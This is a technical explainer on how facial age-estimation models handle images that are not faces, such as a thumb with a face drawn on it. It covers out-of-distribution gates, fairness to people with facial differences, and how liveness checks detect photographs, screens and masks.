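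Softmax is a problem when the image contains no face, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a model scores three possible ages at 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. Even if low scores for every age meant that the picture matched none of them, softmax would remove that information.

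Ordinal models use the fact that ages come in order. For ages 0 to 100, such a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, from "older than 0?" to "older than 99?", and the estimated age is the number of questions to which it gives a probability above one half:

estimated age = number of ages k for which P(older than k) > 0.5

Early versions could give contradictory answers, such as that someone was probably older than 20 but probably not older than 18. *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* (2019) introduced CORAL, a design that prevents this. All the questions in CORAL share the same feature weights, and each has its own constant, so the probabilities can only fall as the age in the question rises. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) explains how a later design, CORN, prevents the same contradictions by multiplying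 probabilities. For example, CORN multiplies the probability that someone is older than 19 by the probability that a person older than 19 is also older than 20. The result is the probability that they are older than 20, which can't exceed the probability that they are older than 19.

This consistency improves the age estimates, but it may remove a crude warning of errors. In the CORAL experiments, an older ordinal network gave contradictory outputs more often when its age estimate was wrong. A developer could have used those contradictions to flag unreliable estimates. CORAL produces none, even when the image shows an object instead of a face.

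None of these designs has an output for "not a face". Direct regression can only return a number. DEX always divides a total probability of 100% among 101 ages. If every yes/no output of an ordinal model is "no", the predicted age is 0. A basic model that sorts users into age bands also has no output for "not a face".

A more specialised final layer doesn't seem to help with unfamiliar pictures either. Paplhám and Franc trained the main designs on the same data with the same network, then tested them on collections of faces new to the models. Every design did much worse on these than on faces from the collection it was trained on, and no specialised design was significantly better than ordinary classification.

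An age model can be much less accurate on faces from a collection it wasn't trained on. *Fair and accurate age prediction using distribution aware data curation and augmentation* (Cao, Berend and colleagues, 2020) tested models trained on MORPH-2, a collection in which about 80% of the faces are African American. Their average MAE was 2.69 years on MORPH-2 and 10.10 years on three other collections. For models trained on the more varied UTKFace collection, the error rose from 5.23 years on UTKFace to 8.07 years on other collections. All of these pictures were of human faces, so a published MAE is a poor guide to a model's accuracy even on faces from another source.

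### How a single age hides doubt

A small example shows what the expected value leaves out. Suppose a model has five age bands and represents each by its midpoint. Rothe and colleagues used a similar arrangement, with the average age of the training pictures in each band, and found that ten bands worked almost as well as 101 separate ages. The table gives invented probabilities for three images:

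| Age band | Midpoint | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–17 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 18–27 | 23 | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| 28–37 | 33 | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| 38–47 | 43 | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| 48–57 | 53 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| **Estimated age** | | **33** | **33** | **33** |
| **Standard deviation** | | **3.2 years** | **14.1 years** | **20 years** |

For image A, the calculation is 0.05 × 23 + 0.90 × 33 + 0.05 × 43 = 33. The model puts 90% of the probability on age 33. For B, it gives every age the same probability, and for C it gives a 50% chance that the person is a minor. All three images still produce an estimated age of 33, so a rule that accepts anyone whose estimate is 25 or more will accept all three.

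In this design, a developer can easily recover the missing information by saving the probabilities and calculating their spread. Rothe and colleagues point out that the distribution gives some idea of the model's confidence, which direct regression cannot provide. But the information only helps if the age check uses it. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reduces the output of classification models to the expected value and compares only that number with a threshold of 13.

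Averaging several models can hide uncertainty in the same way. The winning version of DEX averaged the outputs of 20 networks. If ten networks estimated 15 and ten estimated 45, the result would be 30, although no network had estimated an age near 30.

Even a narrow distribution does not prove that the image contains a face. Image A could be a thumb if the network also produces narrow distributions for thumbs.

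### What networks do far from their training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of classifier becomes extremely confident about some inputs that look nothing like its training data. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

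When all of an image's pixel values are multiplied by a growing factor α, the input eventually stays in one region. The class scores then change at constant rates, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others widens. For two classes with scores of 2α and α, softmax gives the leading class a probability of 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. The theorem holds for almost every starting direction, under a mild condition on the network's weights.

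Real images have a limited range of brightness, so a photograph's pixel values can't be multiplied by a million. Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, so they also tested valid pictures. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence in its top choice was 94.9% on new pictures of the same kinds. It was still 80.0% on pictures of house numbers and 73.8% on pictures of classrooms, although neither belongs to any of the ten categories. A network that spread its probability evenly across the categories would have had a confidence of 10%.

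In another experiment, random noise was multiplied by just enough to make the network 99.9% confident, then clipped to valid pixel values. The CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of these images. A camera is unlikely to capture such patterns by accident, but they show that limiting the range of pixel values does not in itself give much protection against overconfidence.

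*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that the outputs of simple ReLU networks approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. A model that estimates age by direct regression could therefore, in principle, return an age of 300 or −40, which would alert a developer. The expected value in DEX always falls between 0 and 100, so even a meaningless result looks like a plausible age.

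Later experiments found a different pattern with less extreme images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets and found that the networks' outputs often move towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. The constant is usually close to the best answer a model could give without looking at the input. If you had to guess strangers' ages without seeing them, and lost points for the square of each error, your best guess would be the average age.

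The constant b in the regression formula helps explain this. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features in the later layers of a network. Suppose the average age in the training data is 35, b is also 35, and the features of a 15-year-old's face contribute −20. If an unfamiliar picture produces the same pattern of features at a tenth of the strength, they contribute −2, and the estimate is 33. The network has learned to adjust an average, so weak features leave its estimate close to that average.

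The same reasoning gives a fallback for each of the main designs, if the features carry no information at all:

| Design | Output without useful features | Resulting age |
|---|---|---|
| Direct regression with squared error | The constant that fits the training ages best | Average training age |
| Classification with expected value | The share of training pictures at each age | Average training age |
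| Ordinal model | The share of training pictures above each age | Median training age |

Kang and colleagues trained a model on UTKFace to predict an age and a standard deviation, then tested it on increasingly blurred faces. The predictions moved towards the constant, as expected, and the model's features became weaker. When they added impulse noise, which scatters random specks over a picture, the features became stronger, the predictions moved away from the constant and the estimated ages rose.

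The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They plot the drift as a statistical distance between distributions, so the results do not show how many years the estimates moved. The experiment used blurred and speckled faces, so it is only indirect evidence about objects.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because the theorem by Hein and colleagues is about inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly studied images that a camera could record. The CIFAR-10 measurements partly fit both accounts. When the pictures changed to classrooms, confidence fell from 94.9% to 73.8%, towards the constant, but it stayed far above the 10% that a complete return to the constant would give. We therefore can't assume that an age model's confidence will always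 be low, or always be high, when it receives a strange picture.

Tests on unfamiliar faces also give some evidence that training ages carry over into estimates. Rothe and colleagues trained a model on MORPH images, whose ages peaked in the early twenties and again around 40. When they tested it on the competition images, whose ages had a different distribution, its estimates also had two peaks.

### What could have made the thumb a teenager

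In the reported thumb clip, the age check returned 13 to 15. If the clip is genuine and an age model processed the thumb, the research suggests two explanations. Both are inferences, because no published test has run a drawn-on thumb through a known age model.

The thumb may have produced weak features, leading the model to fall back on the average age in its training data. In the public collections, that average would normally be an adult age. The competition images that Rothe and colleagues used cover ages 20 to 40 best, their MORPH subset starts at 16, and the large CACD collection of celebrities has few people under 20. Balancing the ages wouldn't necessarily help, because a training set with equal numbers of people at every age from 0 to 100 has an average age of 50.

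Alternatively, the model may have responded strongly to the thumb's skin. If uneven texture raises the estimate, as Kang and colleagues suspect, smooth skin should lower it. A thumb has no crow's feet or beard, so a model that relies on such signs might give it a low age. Drawn lines could raise the estimate if the model processed them as wrinkles.

A result of 13 to 15 seems to favour the smooth-skin explanation only if the training set was mostly adult. A supplier that has to separate 12-year-olds from 16-year-olds has good reason to collect many pictures of minors. If its training set covered ages 5 to 25 evenly, the average would be 15, and a model that defaults to the average could produce the reported result. The clip alone is not enough to choose between the explanations without knowing the training data.

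An experiment could separate them:

- Train two copies of the same age model on faces from the same age range, but in different proportions, so that the average age is 15 in one set and 40 in the other.
- Check that both copies still estimate the ages of real faces reasonably well.
- Show both copies many thumbs with the same drawn face, some with smooth skin and some with wrinkled skin, and also the same thumbs without the drawing.

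If the models default to the average age in their training data, the two copies' estimates for the same thumb should differ by up to 25 years, and skin texture should make little difference. If the models associate smooth skin with youth, both copies should give lower ages to smooth thumbs than to wrinkled ones. Both effects may well be present, in which case the experiment would show how much each contributes. The thumbs without drawings would show whether the ink changes the estimate. The researchers would need to feed the crops directly to the age model, because the face detector might otherwise reject most of the thumbs and leave only an unusual few.

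### Could the model have judged the thumb's age correctly?

A third possibility is that the thumb belonged to a teenager and the model judged its skin correctly. Hands do show signs of age. In a study of hand and face photographs of 1,454 women, the models' estimates were off by an average of 4.1 years from faces and 4.7 years from hands. Some press reports swap the two figures, making hands look like the better guide.

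A model trained on hands achieved an error of 4.7 years, which is impressive for pictures without a face. Its training data pairs thousands of knuckles, veins and patches of skin with their owners' true ages, so it can learn how each changes with age. A face model has no such training on hands. It may have learned something general about skin, but it also relies on eyes, a nose and a mouth being in particular places.

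Rothe and colleagues tested which parts of a face matter to DEX by covering one strip of the picture at a time. Covering the eyes increased the error the most, followed by the strip between the nose and the upper lip. On a thumb with a face drawn on it, those places contain ink or bare skin. The hand study doesn't suggest that a face model would get useful information about age from either. That study also used photographs of women, so it is weak evidence about whether a 14-year-old's hand can be distinguished from an adult's.

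Researchers could test this fairly simply by photographing the thumbs of people aged 8 to 80, running the pictures through a face model, and checking whether the estimates rise with the owners' true ages. The average error alone could be misleading. If most volunteers were about 30, a model that returned 30 for every thumb would have a small average error even though it couldn't distinguish young thumbs from old ones.

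### When software carries on without a face

An age model can receive a picture of an object even when the face detector has worked correctly. Developers have to choose what their software does when the detector finds no face, and some have chosen to send the image to the age model anyway.

Rothe and colleagues report that DEX used the entire image when its detector found no face, which happened in fewer than 0.2% of images. This was sensible in a competition where every picture was supposed to contain a face and needed an estimate. In an age check, the same rule would send a photograph of an empty chair to the age model, even though the detector had correctly found no face.

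Rothe and colleagues also published seven examples of bad estimates. The people in the pictures looked between 11 and 62 years old, but all the estimates were between 26 and 44. A child who looked 11 was estimated at 26.35, and someone who looked 15 at 27.25, so both would have passed a threshold of 25. Failures happened mainly because the detector found no face or the wrong one, or because the picture was in poor condition, for instance very dark. The narrow range of estimates is what you would expect if the model had drifted towards the average of its training data. However, seven selected failures are weak evidence, and the paper does not specify which cause applied to which picture.

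DeepFace, an open-source Python library for analysing faces, stops with an error by default when it finds no face. A developer can switch this off with the `enforce_detection` option, and the library then analyses the whole picture as if it were a face. This is useful, for example, for pictures already cropped so tightly that the detector misses the face.

Switching off DeepFace's check for a detected face makes it easy to produce a misleading demonstration. If DeepFace then gives a sofa an age of 31, this confirms only that the age model gives an age to any image. It doesn't show that the detector found a face in the sofa, or that a commercial age check would accept it. Anyone investigating a strange result from an age check should therefore first find out whether the detector returned a box. If it didn't, making the detector stricter won't help, because the software runs the age model even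 when no face is detected.

### Language models that can name the object

A multimodal language model takes a picture and a written question and generates a text answer. Unlike DEX, it can answer that the picture shows a thumb or a dog. It doesn't need a separate output for each kind of object, because it can already generate the words for them.

The prompt can remove this ability. Sarridis and colleagues included two of these models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, in their comparison of age estimators. They asked each model how old the person in the image appears to be, added the instruction "Reply with only a single integer number representing the age in years," and forbade any explanation. This wording treats every image as a picture of a person, so a model that follows it has to give an age even when the image shows a thumb.

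This was a reasonable prompt for the study because all the pictures showed faces and the researchers needed comparable numbers. LLaVA-1.6 even had the lowest average error of the seven models on unaltered faces. But a developer who copied the prompt into an age check would need another way to reject objects.

A language model told to give an age may instead reply that the image shows no person. If the surrounding software takes the first number in the reply as the age, "This is 1 thumb, not a face" becomes an age of 1. If the reply contains no number, the developer has to decide whether the check should refuse, ask again, or pass the user to another method.

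A model that is allowed to answer "no face" may still give an age. The wording of the prompt can matter a great deal, as it did in Chen and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5. Developers could measure its effect on an age check by showing one model the same thumbs, dogs and dolls under three prompts: one that demands an integer, one that allows an integer or "no face", and one that asks what is in the picture. If the model correctly names the thumb under the third prompt but returns 14 under the first, the error comes from the prompt, and a larger or better-trained model might make the same error.

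## Rejecting images that are not faces

A small age model has no way to indicate that an image shows a thumb, so a developer who wants it to reject objects has to add a gate. The gate scores each image and stops the check if the score falls below a threshold. This is a form of out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting inputs unlike a model's training data. Most of the research uses photographs of everyday things, so it indicates how the methods behave but doesn't provide error rates for age checks.

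### Two measures of a gate

Suppose a gate gives three real faces scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and gives two objects 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a face with an object, and the face has the higher score in five of them. This share, 83%, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve):

AUROC = P(face scores higher than object) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but an operator has to choose a threshold.

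To measure the false-positive rate at 95% true acceptance, testers set a threshold that 95% of real faces pass, then count the objects that also pass. If 45 out of 100 objects pass, the rate is 45%. But researchers also use this label for a second quantity. Wang and Xiao (2026) point out in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that their evaluation code instead catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and reports the share of genuine ones that it rejects. The AUROC is the same either way.

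An age check that accepted only 95% of real faces would turn away 50,000 people in every million. A supplier would probably want a looser threshold, and objects would then pass at higher rates than those published.

### Scores from the model's outputs

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability that a classifier gives to its top answer:

score = the largest of p₁, p₂, … , pₙ

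Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold works better than one might expect. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. But it was more confident about a correctly classified digit than about a noise image about 90% of the time (an AUROC of 90%). A threshold of 50% confidence would have been useless, but one close to the usual scores of real digits would have caught much of the noise.

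The score also tends to be low for ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, so an age check with this gate could refuse people whose ages are hard to estimate. Another problem is that age models can spread probability across neighbouring ages. If a model divides its probability equally among ages 30 to 34, the maximum probability is only 20%, even though the model has narrowed the age to a five-year range. The standard deviation of the predicted ages is a more sensible score for these models.

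Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the class scores zᵢ before softmax turns them into probabilities:

energy = −T × log(e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

T is a constant, usually 1. Familiar images should have low energy. Energy keeps some of the information that softmax removes. Class scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same probabilities as −8, −9 and −10, but the energies of the two sets are −2.4 and 7.6. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier was almost as confident about a picture of a house number (0.99) as about a CIFAR-10 test picture (1.0), but their energies were −7.11 and −11.19. Across six collections of unfamiliar pictures, using energy instead of softmax confidence cut the average false-positive rate from 51% to 33%.

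A third of the unfamiliar pictures still passed, and the energy score fails to reject any object that produces high class scores. The theorem by Hein and colleagues also gives reason for caution here, because if the leading class score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, the energy keeps falling and the input looks more and more familiar.

Neither method works with direct regression, which has no class probabilities or class scores. Ordinal models may not help either. CORAL uses the same feature weights for all its questions, so if a thumb and a 14-year-old's face produce the same weighted sum, they get identical answers, and no score computed from those answers can distinguish them.

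### Distance and disagreement

A gate can avoid this problem by using the features themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average features μ of each class in the training data, and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary around those averages. A new image with features f gets the score

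score = −(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

for the class where this is highest. The formula is a squared distance, called the Mahalanobis distance, with a minus sign so that familiar images score higher. It gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that hardly varies among the training images. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 adds (5/1)² = 25 to the squared distance in the first feature, but only (5/10)² = 0.25 in the second.

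This method can also be used for regression because it doesn't use the final layer. A developer can treat age bands as the classes or calculate one average for all faces.

Lee and colleagues tested gates based on softmax and on distance with a CIFAR-10 classifier, using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. When the gates were set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the softmax gate let through 67.5% of the house numbers and the distance gate 45.5%. The rate fell to 3.6% when the researchers combined distances from several layers of the network and slightly altered each picture to raise its score. They used validation samples to choose how to weight each layer, so the low figure also depends on tuning.

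Measuring the distance between an image's features and those of faces only helps if the network gives thumbs and faces different features. Ordinary age training doesn't reward a network for distinguishing a thumb from a cheek, so it may discard the difference. The HOG detector similarly reduced sea water and cars to nearly the same numbers.

**Disagreement** among several age models is another possible signal. A developer trains M models from different random starting points, runs them all on the same crop, and calculates the variance of their estimates a₁ to a_M around the average ā:

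variance = ((a₁ − ā)² + (a₂ − ā)² + … + (a_M − ā)²) / M

The gate refuses an image when the five models' age estimates have a high variance. This works with every type of age model, including direct regression, but running five models takes about five times as much computing as running one, which is a drawback on a phone.

The gate can also treat a real face as more suspect than an object. Suppose five models estimate a real face at 22, 22, 24, 25 and 27, a standard deviation of 1.9 years, and a thumb at 34, 35, 35, 35 and 36, a standard deviation of only 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is possible if the thumb produces weak features. The experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same faces would then fall back on roughly the same average age, so they would disagree less about the thumb than about the face.

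### Training on hands, animals and drawings

A developer can also collect pictures of hands, animals, drawings and objects and train a classifier to separate them from faces. The classifier computes a score z and converts it into a probability:

p(face) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

During training, the loss is −log p for a face and −log(1 − p) for anything else, where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the image shows a face. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss. If the classifier gives a hand a 99% chance of being a face, the loss is 4.6, compared with 0.01 if it gives a 1% chance. The classifier can be a separate network or an extra output on the age model, so it works with any method of estimating age.

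Liu and colleagues showed how much such examples can help. They trained their CIFAR-10 classifier further on a large collection of web images, raising the energy of those images and lowering that of the familiar ones. The average false-positive rate fell from 33% to 3.3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this energy training is equivalent to a two-class model that separates the familiar images from the outlier collection, so a developer might as well start with the simpler two-class model.

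This approach is limited by the developer's choice of examples. The classifier may learn to reject plain hands but, like a face detector, still accept a hand with a face drawn on it. The developer can add such hands to the collection, but someone may then draw a face on a knee. A fairer test would use a type of object left out of training, for example by training on hands and animals and testing on dolls.

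Mistakes in the "not a face" collection can also hurt real users. Liu and colleagues removed from their web collection any pictures that also appeared in the familiar datasets. An age-check developer would similarly have to find and remove human faces from the non-face pictures, including scarred, swollen or partly covered faces. Any faces left in would train the gate to refuse people who look similar.

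### Why a drawn-on thumb is harder than a wall

Researchers distinguish far inputs, which have little in common with the training data, from near inputs, which resemble it. For an age model, a blank wall is a far input. A face drawn on skin is a near one, because it has the colour and texture of skin and dark marks where the facial features would be.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, tested 16 existing scores and a new one of their own on networks trained to classify ordinary photographs. The table shows false-positive rates at 95% true acceptance for one of these networks, which had learned the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection:

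| Score | Far: wild species (iNaturalist) | Near: objects outside the 1,000 categories (NINCO) | Near: closely related categories (SSB-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 22.9% | 51.9% | 70.2% |
| Energy | 15.5% | 44.8% | 58.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6.2% | 68.1% | 81.4% |
| CORE (the new score) | 6.4% | 40.8% | 58.7% |

Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four methods on the far pictures and the worst on both near sets. A supplier who tested only walls and furniture could easily choose the method that is worst at rejecting drawn-on thumbs. CORE, which adds a feature-based score to energy, did better on the near pictures, but it still accepted 41% of one set and 59% of the other.

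No score was best on all five networks in the study, and some failed badly. On one network, a score based on the nearest training images had an average AUROC of 44.8%, worse than random guessing, when it used only about 1% of the training images. It reached 77.8% when it used all of them.

Other recent results mostly show the same drop:

- Wang and Xiao scored pictures by their closeness to stored training features. The AUROC was 91.2% on far inputs and 79.4% on near ones, for a network trained on 200 ImageNet categories.
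- *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) used a model that compares pictures with written labels. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its AUROC was 96.7% on textures and 84.2% on the near NINCO pictures. With the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it was 99.97% on handwritten digits and 84.2% on CIFAR-10.
- *AOE* (2026) gives results for maximum softmax probability. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC fell only from 90.7% on far inputs to 88.0% on near ones. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, it was higher on the near inputs, at 80.3% against 77.8%.

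As the last result shows, "near" and "far" are rough labels that researchers give to whole collections of images. A set of photographs of places is another exception in Yang and colleagues' results. It counts as far, but 59.6% of its pictures passed the energy gate, compared with 44.8% for the near NINCO set.

In an age check, a gate's performance on near inputs matters more, because the face detector has already rejected most images that look nothing like a face. The non-faces that reach the gate are the ones the detector mistook for faces. A gate could therefore have an excellent AUROC on random objects but add little protection against a thumb with a face drawn on it. Developers should measure the gate's performance on crops that have passed the detector.

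### Face quality checks

Many face systems already reject poor-quality pictures, but a quality check may not catch objects. The main international standard for measuring the quality of a face image is ISO/IEC 29794-5. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes a free implementation called OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality).

OFIQ scores a picture from 0 to 100 on properties such as sharpness, exposure, even lighting, head angle, the distance between the eyes, and whether the eyes are open and the mouth is closed. It also gives an overall score that estimates how useful the picture would be for face recognition, the task the standard was written for. A border agency could use these scores to decide whether to ask a traveller for a better photograph.

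These checks weren't designed to reject things that aren't faces. OFIQ first runs a face detector, then calculates many of its measures from the region and landmarks it finds. If the detector accepts a thumb, a sharp, well-lit picture of it can score well on sharpness and lighting. OFIQ does check that the picture contains a single face, but it does this by comparing the sizes of the detected faces, so a lone thumb detected as a face would pass.

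OFIQ's overall score might be low for a thumb, because OFIQ derives it from the strength of the features in a face recognition network, and unfamiliar images often produce weak features. The score could be a useful extra signal, but a developer would have to test it on objects first. A low score can also mean that a real person is in poor light or has turned away from the camera.

### When the face is real

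Any check that rejects images unlike the faces it was trained on will also reject some people with unusual faces. *Failures in Face Recognition* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an October 2025 WIRED article based on interviews with people with facial differences. Some said that failed face checks had kept them from using public services. Others had struggled to get financial services, and they said that phone unlocking and social media filters often failed too. Some had faced stigma all their lives and felt that the technology was repeating it. Schneier blames engineers who considered too narrow a range of faces, and calls for backup systems that are easy to access.

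Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* provides some numbers. The campaign group surveyed 60 people in 2024, with conditions that included scars, birthmarks and facial paralysis. Among those who had tried each technology:

| Technology | Never worked | Always worked |
|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 12% | 27% |
| Bank and similar secure apps | 14% | 21% |
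| Phone unlocking | 8% | 19% |

Some of the written answers describe what sounds like a gate refusing a real face. One person couldn't open a bank account because an app "would not approve that I was human". Another had a job offer but couldn't complete the background check because identity apps "like YOTI or POST OFFICE ID APP" did not accept the person's face as real. Others described quality checks in passport photo booths that told people with a swollen or partly closed eye to open their eyes.

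Most of the systems in the survey compare a face with a stored picture, which can fail even when the software has correctly found a face, so the percentages are not refusal rates for age checks. The sample was small and self-selected, there was no comparison group, and some respondents weren't sure whether their face or an unrelated fault had caused the problem. Face Equality International acknowledges all of this. The survey is still good evidence that such failures happen and can leave people without a bank account or a job, but measuring how often a gate causes them would require testing the gate on people with and without facial differences.

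### One million users and a hundred objects

A gate might refuse 99% of non-faces and only 1% of real users. If a million people take the age check and 100 of them hold up an object, the gate refuses 99 of the objects. It also refuses 9,999 of the 999,900 real users.

About 99% of the people it refuses have therefore done nothing wrong, and it turns away 101 real users for every object it stops. The balance depends heavily on how many people try to cheat:

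| People who present an object | Objects refused | Objects accepted | Real users refused | Share of refusals that are objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |

A trick that spreads on social media could move a platform down this table within days, so it is reasonable to have a gate ready, and perhaps to tighten it only when attempts increase.

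The 99% is also optimistic if the objects are near inputs. In Yang and colleagues' test, an energy-score threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted 44.8% of the NINCO pictures. Those rates may not hold for faces, but applied to the first row of the table, they would mean refusing 55 objects and 49,995 real users, or about 900 users for each object.

A gate can refuse only 1% of users overall but a much larger share of a small group. Face Equality International cites an estimate that 72 million people worldwide have a facial difference, or about 9,000 in every million. At hypothetical refusal rates of 40% for them and 0.65% for everyone else, the overall rate would still be about 1%. A supplier that published only the overall rate could truthfully say that 99% of users get through.

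Someone who moved the phone during the first scan will probably pass on a second attempt, but someone refused because of a scar will probably fail again. Allowing unlimited attempts also gives people who show the camera an object more chances to find an angle that works.

A refusal does less harm if the app offers another way to prove age. It may then delay the user by a few minutes, and the operator can use a stricter gate. But the alternatives don't suit everyone. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, a commentator's newsletter that offers arguments rather than measurements, points out that a blind person can't see whether an identity card is lined up with the frame on the screen. It also says that a liveness check may mistake the blur from a hand tremor for a sign of spoofing, whereas Machine Heart guessed that a trembling finger helped the thumb to pass.

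## Photographs, screens and masks, and the checks meant to catch them

A filter that rejects non-faces should still accept a photograph of an adult. The liveness check is meant to reject the photograph, using one of a group of methods called presentation attack detection (PAD). Much of the evidence about PAD comes from tests for face recognition and identity checks, where the attacker has a harder task.

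### Any older face will do

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested PAD algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They write that an attacker may want to impersonate a particular person, for instance to get into that person's bank account, or to avoid recognition, for instance when entering a casino. A 14-year-old at an age check needs to do neither, and only has to show a face that the age model puts above the threshold.

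Age checks are easier to fool with a likeness than identity checks are. An impersonator needs a likeness of the victim that gets past presentation attack detection (PAD) and then matches a stored picture. An age check has no stored picture, so PAD is the only defence against a good likeness of an adult. The attacker can also choose from millions of adult faces, or wear a mask that resembles no particular person. On Roblox, an adult who wants to chat with children can do the same with younger faces.

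A real face can also fool an age check if it belongs to someone else. In *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), which reports interviews with children about getting around age checks, a 16-year-old boy describes scanning his own face when Snapchat asked his little sister for her age. The definition of a presentation attack in the ISO/IEC 30107 standards on PAD includes this, since it covers using "human characteristics" to interfere with a system's policy. But PAD has nothing to detect because the face is real, as it was when Cruz Condren's mother scanned her own face for him. A system could catch the swap by comparing the scan with other pictures of the account holder, but that would be face recognition.

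### The two error rates

A PAD system usually gives each picture or video a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. On NIST's scale, −1 means certainly genuine and +1 means certainly an attack. For a threshold T, the two error rates are:

APCER = attacks that score below T ÷ all attacks

BPCER = genuine faces that score T or more ÷ all genuine faces

The names stand for attack presentation classification error rate and bona fide presentation classification error rate. Suppose testers show a system five real faces, five photographs and five masks, and it returns these scores:

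- **Real faces:** −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.2, 0.3
- **Photographs:** 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9
- **Masks:** −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.7

| Threshold | BPCER | APCER for photographs | APCER for masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Raising the threshold spares real users but lets in more attacks. No threshold in the table makes this system good at detecting masks.

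A supplier could hide that weakness by averaging. If it tested 950 photographs and 50 masks at a threshold of 0, and the same rates held, the system would accept 30 of 1,000 attacks, an overall rate of 3%. Masks would still get past it 60% of the time. Testers therefore report APCER separately for each type of attack, since attackers can choose the type that works best.

APCER covers only the PAD stage. To pass the whole age check, an attack also needs a high enough age estimate:

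P(attack passes) = APCER × P(estimated age is high enough, given that PAD accepted the attack)

If a photograph of a 45-year-old gets past presentation attack detection (PAD), the age model will almost always classify it as adult. If a clown mask got past PAD 60% of the time, and the age model classified it as adult in only half of those cases, it would pass both checks 30% of the time.

### What a picture can give away

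Passive PAD checks the images for signs that they show a copy of a face. A printer builds up shades from tiny dots of ink, which a camera may record as a regular texture that skin doesn't have. Even if the camera can't resolve the dots, the print may look too smooth because it has lost pores and fine hairs. Paper also reproduces a narrower range of colours than a camera records from a real face.

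A screen has a grid of pixels, and so does the camera sensor. When the grids almost line up, they produce bands known as a moiré pattern. Suppose each screen pixel covers 1.05 camera pixels. The grids drift out of step and come back into step every

1.05 ÷ (1.05 − 1) = 21 camera pixels

so faint bands can appear about 21 pixels apart. The bands change with the device and the distance, so a picture without them may still show a screen. They are also easy to destroy by accident. If the software shrinks a face from 1,000 pixels across to 128, the bands end up less than three pixels apart and may vanish. A PAD model that looks for them therefore needs a much larger picture than a small face detector does.

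Reflections can also reveal a copy of a face. Flat glass and glossy paper tend to reflect a lamp as a single patch, while a real face has separate highlights on the forehead, nose and eyes that move differently as the head turns.

Depth is harder to fake with a flat picture. Suppose a phone is 30 cm from the tip of someone's nose and 42 cm from their ears. If the phone moves slightly sideways, the nose shifts 42/30 = 1.4 times as far across the image as the ears. In a photograph held parallel to the phone, the nose and ears shift by the same amount. A single still doesn't show this movement. A network can estimate depth from the shading in a still, but a photograph of a face has much the same shading as the face itself.

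Most modern systems use a neural network that learns whatever cues separate the genuine pictures in its training data from the attacks. NIST's results suggest that these can include cues outside the face. One set of 1,417 pictures showed people holding a printed photo or a tablet, usually with its frame and their hands in view. Another set of the same size was zoomed in to exclude the frame and hands. Ngan and colleagues found that every algorithm had a higher error rate on the second set. With its threshold set to reject 1% of genuine faces, an algorithm from Idemia missed none of the attacks in the first set and 2.8% in the second. An algorithm from Aware, running in the mode meant to catch people avoiding recognition, missed 8% in the first set and 31% in the second.

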